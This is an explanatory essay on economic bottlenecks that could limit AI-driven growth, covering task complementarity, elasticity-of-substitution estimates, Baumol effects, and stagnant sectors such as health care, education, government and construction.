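# Bottlenecks that could stop AI from speeding up economic growth: sectors, coordination and complementary inputs

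## Economic growth and the case that AI could speed it up

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as the yearly percentage increase, adjusted for inflation, in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up growth by letting machines do work that firms have had to hire people to do. Economists disagree widely about how much, and much of the disagreement concerns bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks whose limited supply holds down total output even when other inputs become abundant. For example, a drug company that gets its chemical analysis almost for free still has to wait for its clinical trials.

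Production draws on two broad inputs, labour and capital. Labour is the work people do, and capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other made things that help to produce more. Economists who study automation divide the work further into tasks, which are units of work needed for production that a person or a machine may perform. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history.

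Output can also grow faster than the inputs do. Economists attribute the difference to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. The calculation weights each input by its share of income, which in rich countries is about a third for capital and two-thirds for labour. So if capital and labour each grow by 1% in a year and GDP grows by 3%, the inputs account for one percentage point and TFP for the other two. Because TFP is a residual, it includes the effects of better management as well as better machines. Over long periods, it still matters more than anything else for living standards. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson describes productivity growth as essentially the speed limit on how fast they can rise.

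People often conflate a one-time rise in the level of output with a lasting rise in its growth rate when they make claims about AI. Suppose AI makes an economy 20% more productive and the gain takes ten years to spread. Growth is about 1.8 percentage points a year higher for those ten years, then returns to its old rate, leaving the country 20% richer than it would have been. If AI instead raised growth permanently from 2% to 3% a year, output would be only about 10% above its old path after ten years, but it would pass 20% in the nineteenth year and reach 63% after fifty. In the first few years of a boom, nobody could tell from growth figures alone which of the two was under way.

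### Two per cent a year

In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) showed that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years and has never strayed far from that trend. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and grows almost twentyfold in 150. Americans barely used electricity in 1870. They have since adopted it, along with cars, antibiotics, computers, the internet and smartphones, but the long-run growth rate has not changed.

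Several of these inventions are general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. For example, once families had wired their houses for electric light, manufacturers had a reason to develop refrigerators and washing machines that ran off the same supply. One would have expected these technologies, more than any others, to raise the growth rate.

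Jones's explanation is that ideas get harder to find. Each great invention runs into diminishing returns, so the economy needs the next one just to stay on its trend. AI might then be the latest such invention, keeping growth at 2% for another fifty years. That is hard to rule out, because nobody can observe how the American economy would have grown without electricity. In the same talk, however, Jones treated an unchanged 2% as the worst case, and said he was persuaded that AI would change things profoundly over about 25 years.

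How steady growth looks also depends on where the chart begins. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that constant growth is a recent anomaly and that the world's growth rate accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. They also cite Michael Kremer's model of the million years before that, in which growth sped up because more food supported more people, who had more ideas. In that model, labour was an input that accumulated as output grew. In today's rich countries, higher output no longer increases the population, and the case for acceleration is that machines could become the input that accumulates instead.

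### Why capital cannot do it yet

Capital already accumulates, because a country invests part of each year's output in new machines, which add to the output it can invest from the next year. This process doesn't become self-sustaining because capital and labour are complements, meaning that each becomes more valuable when there is more of the other. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier version of the review for readers outside economics, use bicycle frames and wheels as an extreme example. Every frame needs two wheels, so a workshop that doubles its stock of frames without buying more wheels sells no more bicycles.

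Most inputs are less rigid than that. Economists use the elasticity of substitution (σ) to measure how easily one input or good can replace another. If the price of one falls by 1% relative to the other, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by σ per cent. For bicycle frames and wheels, σ is zero. For food and other goods it is low but above zero. Cheap clothes cannot replace food, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. If σ is below 1, no amount of one input makes up for the lack of the other, and the scarce input takes a growing share of spending. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other.

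Trammell and Korinek take σ for capital and labour to be no greater than 1 at present. If it is below 1, each machine added to a fixed workforce raises output by less than the one before, and output approaches a ceiling set by the number of workers and their productivity. One driver, for example, gets little more done with ten excavators than with one. Growth in income per person then has to come from technology that makes each hour of labour more productive, and in the developed world such technology has advanced at about 2% a year.

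### What full automation would change

Suppose now that machines can do every task, including the building of machines. Capital and labour become perfect substitutes, and output takes a very simple form:

Y = AK + BL

Here K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are their productivities. A can be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then once machines do nearly all the work, their number grows at a rate of about sA − d. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine produces half its own cost in a year, people save 30% of output, and 5% of machines wear out. The economy then grows by 10% a year indefinitely, without any new inventions. If inventors also keep raising A, the growth rate rises each year. Trammell and Korinek picture robots that double their numbers in the first year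 and triple them in the second. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, though wages may rise or fall.

An obvious reply is that machines cannot build land. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by supposing that natural resources keep a fixed 5% of income, which amounts to setting σ between resources and everything else at exactly 1. In the long run capital grows as fast as output. Write g for the growth rate of output and α for capital's share of income. Growth is then TFP growth plus α times g, and rearranging gives

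g = TFP growth / (1 − α)

With α at its current value of a third, TFP growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 1.5% for a fixed workforce. Full automation raises α to 95%, and the same TFP growth then supports output growth of 20%. A modest resource share therefore leaves most of the acceleration in place. However, this result depends on σ. If σ were below 1, resources would eventually slow growth to the rate at which people learned to use them better.

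The second step in the case is automated research. Jones uses computers to explain how ideas differ from machines. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but all the workers can use the same new idea at once. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, and so, in the long run, on how many people are looking for new ones. Software that did research would remove this dependence on the number of people.

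Whether that is enough to keep growth rising turns on a ratio. In the standard model the growth rate of technology is proportional to

(research effort)^λ / (level of technology)^β

where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. A lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by λ/β per cent. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third, from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on US data. Now let machines do all the research while production still depends on people. A 1% improvement in technology yields 1% more output, which pays for 1% more research machines, which improve technology by another third of a per cent. The next round adds a ninth, and the series dies out at one and a half times the original improvement. With a workforce growing at 1% a year, long-run technology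 growth goes from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, which is an acceleration of a sort but nothing like an explosion.

Growth could be much faster in the interim. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Such a surge would be large, but like the 20% gain described above, it would be a one-time increase. Korinek and colleagues note that a one-time increase in research input raises the long-run level of ideas but does not change their long-run growth rate.

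The figure of one third is an average, and the ratio is higher in the fields closest to AI. Trammell and Korinek derive a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for software, assuming that neither field borrowed much from progress elsewhere. With a ratio above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last. However, the standard model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that implausible because research has to be divided into separate useful pieces and put back together, though it still predicts that automated research will eventually produce a technological explosion. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone has an ambiguous effect on growth, while automating production alone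 almost certainly speeds it up. They add that research may not be the only thing automated for long, because automated researchers could work on automating production.

The third step joins the other two: higher output pays for more machines and for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe two loops, a technological one in which research in one field helps research in others, and an economic one in which extra output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate itself keeps rising, if the two together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. (Some authors use the phrase for any growth above 30% a year.) In Trammell and Korinek's version, with research fully automated and σ in production equal to 1, the condition is short enough to check by hand:

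λ/β > 1 − α

The right-hand side is the share of production that still depends on inputs that cannot accumulate. That share is now about two thirds, so a ratio of one third is far too low. If production were fully automated, only the 5% for natural resources would remain, and a ratio of one third would be more than enough. Taken literally, the mathematics then implies infinite output at a finite date. That is physically impossible, so the serious claim is that the economy would follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or something else limited growth.

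### Most of the work, but not all

Few people who accept the premise dispute this logic. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth when AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Whether explosive growth requires automating most tasks or all of them depends on σ. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating as little as 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth explosive. They set σ between tasks at 1, an assumption they acknowledge rules out bottlenecks from the work that only people can do.

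When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, tasks are weak links, and the scarcest ones limit total output. Tasks that still depend on people, physical processes or permission can then hold back growth even if AI does most of the work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks growth may well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. He points out that a person today has 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s, but is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

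## Weak links: why making some tasks free may add little to output

How far the scarce tasks hold back the rest depends on how tasks combine into output. Economists usually describe this with a production function in which σ is the same between every pair of tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use one that, for n tasks, comes to

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

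Y₁ is the amount of the first task that the economy performs, Y₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The weights α add up to 1 and reflect how much each task matters. σ here measures how well more of one task, such as drawing up plans for houses, makes up for less of another, such as laying bricks. It doesn't measure how well a machine replaces a worker, because a unit of a task counts the same whether a person or a machine performs it.

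An example with two equally weighted tasks shows what σ does. Suppose the economy starts with one unit of each, so output is also 1. Machines then perform more and more of the first task (the plans), while the second (the bricks) stays at one unit.

At σ = 0, output equals the smaller of the two amounts, so extra plans add nothing. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function reduces to 2/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). Ten times as many plans then raise output by 82%, but no number of plans can more than double it, because the term for bricks never shrinks. Output has such a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. At σ = 1, the function becomes the square root of Y₁ times the square root of Y₂. The ceiling disappears, and every tenfold increase in plans multiplies output by about 3.2. When σ is above 1, bricks are not essential. At σ = 2, an economy with no bricklaying would still produce a quarter of its original output.

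| σ | Output with ten times as much of one task | Output with unlimited amounts of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, the first tenfold increase in the supply of plans brings nearly the whole gain, so multiplying the supply by a million adds little more than multiplying it by ten. At σ = 0.75, most of the gain comes after the first tenfold increase.

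Jones and Tonetti also keep the list of tasks fixed. For example, their model treats tilling soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor as successive procedures for the same task. They fix the list because new tasks are awkward to model when tasks are complements, and each additional essential task is another that can run short. The model therefore leaves out entirely new products, which are one way an economy might get around a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new products and report that many of its predictions were the same.

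### Free software and free cognitive work

The same function shows what an economy would gain if machines could perform some group of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Nobody can observe the weights α directly, but in a competitive market they show up in what people pay. The cost share of a task, meaning the fraction of total spending that goes to it, is

sᵢ = αᵢ(Yᵢ/Y)^ρ

and the shares of all the tasks add up to 1. Now let the output of one group of tasks, with a combined share s, go to infinity. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so the group's term in the production function shrinks to zero. Only the terms for the other tasks remain, and together they made up 1 − s of the original total. If nothing about those other tasks changes,

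(new output / old output)^ρ = 1 − s

which rearranges to

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When the share s is small, the gain is roughly s times σ/(1 − σ). That multiplier is 0.43 at σ = 0.3, 1 at σ = 0.5, and 3 at σ = 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula first to software, which accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise output by about 0.9% at σ = 0.3 and by 2% at σ = 0.5. Their second case is far more ambitious. They suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, meaning anything that a remote worker could do at a computer. They take half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP to be pay for such work, so s is one third. Output then rises by 19% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and by 238% at 0.75. (Their draft of March 2026 prints 18% for the first of these, but the formula gives 19%.)

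These are one-time gains in the level of output. Even the 50% gain, spread over a decade, would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, but only during that decade.

A low σ only partly explains why the software result looks absurdly small. The other reason is that the 2% covers only what the economy now pays for the things software already does. Unlimited software would presumably also take on work that people do today, such as bookkeeping and claims handling, and the cost of that work is part of labour's share. Estimating the full value of free software would therefore require the share of costs that software could take over once it was free. That share could be anywhere between 2% and the full third in the cognitive case, or more if software also ran robots.

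### Small changes and large ones

In a talk in May 2026, Jones summarised the software case as the rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule works only for small shares and only when σ is 0.5. It is easy to confuse with Hulten's theorem, a much more general result about small improvements that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, a 1% gain in an activity's productivity raises total output in an efficient economy by 1% times the activity's share, which for the tasks in this model is the cost share. If software improves by 1%, output rises by 0.02%, whatever σ is.

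Economists like the theorem because it lets them estimate the effect of a new technology from spending data alone. Daron Acemoglu used it in 2024, multiplying the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving. His estimate, as Jones and Tonetti report it, was that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. The method is sound if the savings per task are modest, but it can be very inaccurate if they are large, because the cost share changes. With σ below 1, people spend a smaller fraction of their income on a task as it gets cheaper, so each further improvement adds less to output. For software at σ = 0.5, if firms get twice as much out of it, the theorem predicts a gain in output of 1.4%, and the production function gives 1.0%. For a tenfold improvement, the two figures are 4.7% and 1.8%. For an infinite improvement, the theorem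 predicts infinite output, while the production function gives a gain of only 2%.

For losses, the theorem errs in the opposite direction, understating the damage. If the economy lost 90% of its software, the theorem would predict a fall in output of about 4.5%, while the production function gives 15% at σ = 0.5 and about half of all output at σ = 0.3. A small cost share is therefore a poor guide to how much an economy depends on an input. It measures the value of having slightly more of that input, which can be almost nothing when the input is plentiful, even if it is essential.

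### When the freed workers move

The infinite-automation formula also assumes that the output of the remaining tasks stays fixed. In the cognitive case, this means that AI takes over the work of everyone who sits at a computer, and none of them moves to other work. Jones and Tonetti do not take the further step of dropping this assumption for the cognitive case.

Suppose that all the people and machines in the freed tasks move to the remaining ones and work equally well there. The freed tasks used a fraction s of all inputs, so the remaining tasks now have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs as before, and their output rises in the same proportion. Multiplying this by the earlier gain gives

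(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

because σ/(1 − σ) + 1 equals 1/(1 − σ). With s at one third and σ at 0.3, the exponent rises from 0.43 to 1.43, and the gain rises from 19% to about 78%. The new exponent is not exotic. It appears in an appendix to Jones and Tonetti's paper, in a simplified model where workers are equally good at every task and automation concentrates them on fewer tasks.

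The 78% is an upper bound on what the existing people and machines could produce. It assumes that accountants could wire a house as well as today's electricians, and that capital could be moved to any use, such as from office blocks to cranes. A less generous version lets workers move but leaves the machines where they are. If cognitive and other workers earn the same on average, the cognitive workers who move are half the workforce. The amount of work in the remaining human tasks then doubles, while the tasks that machines already performed stay as they were, and output rises by 48% at σ = 0.3.

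| σ | Remaining tasks stay fixed | Only workers move | Workers and machines move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% | 406% |

Even the middle column is optimistic for the first several years, because retraining takes time, some people would retire instead, and those with a talent for the remaining work have often chosen it already. But a richer economy would also invest in more machines, which none of the columns includes. Jones and Tonetti's full simulations do let workers and machines move and new capital accumulate.

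Moving resources from automated tasks to the remaining ones matters more as automation goes further. If machines took over tasks that make up 90% of all costs and no resources moved, output at σ = 0.3 would be 2.7 times as high. If all the freed resources moved and were equally productive in their new tasks, output would be 27 times as high, because the whole economy would be working on tasks that used to make up only 10% of costs.

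AI could also help people with the tasks that it cannot perform. The model rules this out by assuming that computers do nothing for a worker whose task is purely human. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critique of the paper, suggests that people and machines may perform the bottleneck tasks jointly, which is closer to how many people use AI now. For example, an electrician with a system that diagnoses faults can get through more houses in a day. If such help made all the remaining work 20% more productive, the 19% gain would become 43% without anyone changing jobs. When σ is low, a modest productivity gain in the remaining tasks can therefore raise output more than unlimited amounts of the freed ones.

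### How low is σ?

Official statistics record what firms pay for workers and machines but not how much of each task firms perform, so Jones and Tonetti infer σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. When wages rise relative to the price of machines, firms can rely more on the tasks that machines already perform, which is easier when σ is higher. They can also hand more tasks over to machines. The capital–labour elasticity includes both responses, so it should be higher than σ and can serve as an upper bound.

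Economists have estimated this elasticity for half a century, and their results vary widely. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many models assume for convenience. They also found signs of publication bias. The less precise estimates tended to be larger, whereas they would err about equally in both directions if researchers published every result. This suggests that many small or insignificant estimates were never published. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries, and to those that use information on how firms choose their capital as well as their labour, lowers it further to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 0.6. Gechert and colleagues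 acknowledge that what counts as best practice is partly subjective.

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) builds its estimate up from individual factories, using differences in local wages across the United States. Within a factory, the elasticity is between about 0.3 and 0.5. When wages rise, factories that use a lot of machinery also win customers from those that use a lot of labour, which accounts for about a third of all substitution. For US manufacturing as a whole, the elasticity is between 0.5 and 0.7. If firms also change the technologies available to them in response to wages, it is higher, but still below 1. Alwyn Young's 2025 estimates, which Jones and Tonetti cite, are around 0.4 to 0.5.

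Some well-known estimates are above 1. Oberfield and Raval list 1.25 from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who compared trends in the price of capital across countries, and 1.3 to 1.6 from Thomas Piketty. They explain that the disagreement has lasted so long because firms may use more machines per worker when either prices or technology change, and national data over time cannot separate the two causes. Using wage differences between places avoids much of this problem, which is a good reason to trust the lower estimates more.

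All this makes it likely that σ between tasks is below 1, but it does not single out 0.3. An upper bound of 0.5 to 0.7 is compatible with both 0.3 and 0.5. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main value in January 2026 slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* and had moved to 0.3 by March. Both choices are defensible, but the change cuts the gain from free cognitive work from 50% to 19%.

Estimates for different kinds of worker may be a better guide to the cognitive case than estimates for capital and labour. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, by Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, gathers 729 estimates of how easily employers can substitute between skilled and unskilled workers. The average in the literature is 1.9, but after correcting for publication bias and measurement errors, the paper puts the US figure at 0.6 to 0.9. Skilled work is not the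 same as cognitive work, and this figure too is probably an upper bound for tasks, since workers in one group can take on some of the other's tasks. Still, in the formula, free cognitive work raises output by 84% if σ is 0.6 and makes it 38 times as high if σ is 0.9. When σ is near 1, whether weak links matter much depends on differences too small for any study to detect reliably.

Another reason for caution is that the estimates come from firms' responses to fairly ordinary differences in wages and prices. The formula assumes that σ stays the same when the price of a task falls to zero, and nobody has data on that.

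### The falling income share of computers

Computers are the closest real example of an input becoming almost free. Jones and Tonetti chart the share of US private business sector income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, the growth in cheap computing should have raised the share, and if σ were exactly 1, the share should have stayed constant. We would expect a fall if σ is below 1.

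The direction of the change supports weak links, but its size is much harder to interpret. Suppose that American firms now use a hundred times as much computing, relative to total output, as they did in 2000. If computers had kept to the same tasks and σ were 0.3, their share of income would have fallen from 4.3% to about a ten-thousandth of one per cent. The actual fall, to 3.0%, implies a σ of about 0.93 if taken at face value. But firms probably kept giving computers new tasks, which offset most of the fall. This fits Jones and Tonetti's historical accounts, in which the spread of machines to new tasks keeps capital's share from collapsing. If so, the chart cannot show how low σ is. It also shows that the assumption of a fixed set of tasks, which makes free software worth only 2%, was a poor description of the last great fall in the price of computing.

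Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP*, studied nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, separating information and communication technology (ICT) equipment from intellectual property (IP), which includes software and research. The income share of ICT equipment fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, much as in the United States, but the share of IP rose from 3.6% to 5.1%. Jones and Tonetti's figures come from official data on information processing equipment, so some of the American decline may reflect a shift in spending from hardware to software.

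Jerbashian also estimates that the elasticity of substitution with labour is above 1 for equipment and intellectual property combined, and below 1 for buildings and other traditional capital. This need not contradict a low σ between tasks, because software may easily replace workers in the tasks it can perform without making up for a shortage of bricklayers. But Jerbashian's results do suggest that estimates for machinery in general, which mostly cover older kinds of capital, understate how readily firms shift work to digital technology.

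### When machines can do the scarce task

The estimates all describe economies where people did the scarcest tasks because no machine could. If machines do every task, doubling their number doubles output even at σ = 0, and the ceiling in the brick example disappears. This is the main objection in Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones. The post argues that the important questions are how fast automation happens and when general-purpose robots arrive, and it predicts that robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade.

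Jones and Tonetti would accept the logic, since growth in their own model explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links, but they disagree about how long that takes. They think some tasks will probably need people for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. A low σ doesn't show who is right, but it makes the timing matter more, because most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. At σ = 0.3, with everything else fixed, output rises by only 35% if tasks that make up half of all costs become free, but to about seven times its original level if the share is 99%.

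However, σ still matters for physical inputs such as energy and land. Bayesian Investor expects such weak links to limit growth after 2030. If everything became free except one input that makes up 5% of today's costs, and the supply of that input stayed fixed, output would rise to 3.6 times its current level at σ = 0.3 and to 20 times at σ = 0.5. It would rise further only if the supply of that input grew.

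Critics also doubt that the scarce tasks will stay scarce for as long as past experience suggests. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that inventors would instead concentrate on the bottlenecks, where they would earn the most. The brick example shows how strong this incentive could become. At σ = 0.5, doubling the amount of bricklaying raises output by a third when plans are also scarce. Once plans are free, it doubles output, and all spending goes on bricks. But a strong incentive may not produce a working machine. Builders have wanted to mechanise bricklaying for more than a century, and people still lay most bricks by hand.

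## Sectors that resist automation, and whether they hold back the rest

Bricklaying is one of many activities in which productivity has barely risen for decades. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol worked out what happens when such activities exist alongside others that improve quickly. His best-known example was a string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a piece by Beethoven as musicians did in 1826, but they have to be paid much more, because other employers would otherwise hire them away. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to things that take less work to make each year. Economists call this rise in the relative cost and spending share of slowly improving activities the Baumol effect or, in older writing, Baumol's cost disease.

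The previous section's example of plans and bricks can show how the effect changes growth. With σ = 0, every house needs one set of plans and one unit of bricklaying, but this time people can change jobs. Designers and bricklayers start out equally productive, so half the workforce does each job. Designers then become 10% more productive every year, while bricklayers do not improve.

Once designers are A times as productive as bricklayers, one designer keeps A bricklayers busy. The economy then needs only a fraction 1/(1 + A) of its workers as designers, and everybody else lays bricks. Only the designers' part of the work is improving, so

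growth of output = 10% × 1/(1 + A)

| Years | Designers' productivity (A) | Share of workers laying bricks | Output | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 72% | 1.44 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 87% | 1.74 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 117 | 99% | 1.98 | 0.1% |

Growth falls from 5% a year to about 1.3% after 20 years, even though designers keep improving at the same rate. If both jobs pay the same, bricklaying's share of spending equals its share of workers, so it also rises from 50% to 87%. Output can at most double, because eventually almost everyone lays bricks. Faster progress in design only makes output approach that limit sooner. If AI made designers a thousand times as productive overnight, output would nearly double once people had changed jobs, and then growth would stop.

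Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, looked for this pattern in US industry data from 1948 to 2001. Sectors with stagnant technology became relatively more expensive, and the shift towards them lowered overall productivity growth. But Americans also bought relatively less from these sectors as their relative prices rose, so their real output fell relative to the rest of the economy. That could not happen in the example, where every house needs its bricks. Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease*, finds that the effect becomes less important as countries develop and causes only minor declines in productivity growth. So stagnant sectors have slowed growth, but only mildly. Neither study covers a period in which half the economy improved by 10% a year and the other half did not improve.

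### Slow growth in a much richer economy

Growth can fade to zero at very different standards of living. Suppose buyers can make do with fewer bricks per set of plans, so that σ is above zero but still below 1. Growth still fades to zero as plans become free, but by then output has risen by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − σ)), which follows from the previous section's formula for the case where workers can move. The factor is 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5, 16 at σ = 0.75, and about 1,000 at σ = 0.9.

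GDP growth can understate how much more people have. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its current share of spending, so a good that becomes almost free has little effect on the total. For example, an evening's reading light was once a noticeable expense for a working family but now costs next to nothing, so a further fall in its price would hardly affect GDP. GDP also tends to miss the benefits of new goods. If AI made legal advice, tuition and software as cheap as light, measured growth could be slow even though people had far more of all three.

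This is a good reason not to read too much into the growth rate, but it does not apply when σ = 0. People with unlimited plans and twice as many houses are only twice as well off, however the statistics are corrected. The argument requires that buyers can already substitute to some extent, or that inventors give them new ways to do so, as happened with the string quartet. Baumol himself wrote in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, and most people today hear string quartets without hiring four musicians.

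### The sectors and their records

Health care, education, construction, government and personal services are the usual candidates for a large stagnant sector. Private health care, education and social assistance together produced 8.7% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Value Added by Industry* (2026) in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. In the same series, "other services", the official category closest to personal services, accounted for 2.1%. Government's share is 11.2%, calculated by subtracting the 88.8% share of private industries in the official table *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024). Construction's share is 4.5%, according to the Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline*. The job shares below are rounded and come from the government's payroll counts for 2024.

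| Sector | Share of GDP | Share of payroll jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private health care, education and social assistance | 8.7% (2026) | about 17% |
| Government, including public schools | 11.2% (2023) | about 15% |
| Construction | 4.5% (2024) | about 5% |
| Other services, such as hairdressing and repairs | 2.1% (2025) | about 4% |

Together they make up a little over a quarter of GDP but about two-fifths of jobs, partly because they rely more on people than on machines. The figure for health care and education is lower than the spending shares usually quoted because it leaves out public schools and hospitals, and the drugs and equipment that hospitals buy.

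In health care, AI now drafts clinical notes, reads scans, writes to insurers and suggests diagnoses. Nurses and doctors still examine, inject, operate on, lift and wash patients, and a clinician takes responsibility for the treatment. The sector's productivity is hard to measure because statisticians have trouble separating more expensive care from better care, so much of the evidence that it lags is indirect. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay that predates today's models, cites work on prices by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok. They argue that technology made televisions and food relatively cheap and raised wages generally, which increased the relative price of labour-intensive services such as health care and education.

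Diagnosis is some of the most highly trained work in medicine, and AI's results on simulated cases challenge the view that the sector resists automation. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%.

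But diagnosis is a small part of care. Suppose it accounts for 10% of the sector's costs. At σ = 0.5, making it free would raise the output of care by about 11% if everyone else carried on as before, or by 23% if all the freed staff and equipment moved to other care. Accurate diagnosis may bring a larger benefit by making the rest of the work more useful. If a fifth of treatment is now for the wrong disease, getting every diagnosis right would raise the amount of useful treatment by a quarter, with the same number of nurses and surgeons. But better diagnosis would also find more people who need an operation, which could lengthen the queue for surgeons.

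AI can explain long division to a child at any hour, mark essays and plan lessons, but it does not keep thirty ten-year-olds in a classroom and on task. The Gradient's essay suggests that education may be largely about motivating students and teaching them to get on with others, more than about explaining facts. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which an AI tutor at home does not do. Even if teaching improved, measured productivity could hardly rise, because statisticians value most public education at what it costs to provide.

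The same accounting applies to most of government. Officials use AI to draft letters, sort benefit claims and write software, but police officers and firefighters have to be there in person, and someone has to be accountable for decisions such as revoking a licence or removing a child from a family. If a government office processed claims in half the time with half the staff, the national accounts would mainly show a smaller government. In personal services, AI handles bookings and messages, but a haircut still takes a hairdresser about as long as before. Personal services make up only 2% of GDP, so even doubling their productivity would make little difference to growth.

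### Construction

Construction has the clearest record of poor productivity. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that value added per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. The Richmond Fed, citing a later version of the paper, puts the fall at more than 30%. In manufacturing, which also assembles physical objects, output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

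Part of the decline may be a statistical artefact. Since 1970, the official price index for construction has risen by about 2.1 percentage points a year more than prices in general. If the index misses improvements in quality, such as better insulation, it overstates the rise in prices, and output is underestimated. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjust construction spending with the general price index instead, the sector nearly keeps pace with the economy. But their physical measures of housing construction, which need no price index, also show productivity stagnating or falling. According to the Richmond Fed, Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy later estimated that the bias from unmeasured quality is no more than half a percentage point a year. With that correction, productivity has been roughly flat, which is still very poor.

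A lack of machinery does not explain it either, since the value of construction's capital stock has grown slightly faster than the whole economy's since 1950. The Richmond Fed favours the hypothesis that land-use rules make large projects harder to get approved, so builders take on small ones, their firms stay small, and they have less reason to invest in new methods. The study behind this hypothesis estimates that construction productivity could be 60% higher if construction firms were as large as those in manufacturing. Construction productivity rose quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, so nothing inherent in building prevents progress. AI may draw up plans, estimates and schedules very cheaply, but if this hypothesis is right, those tasks were not what held builders back.

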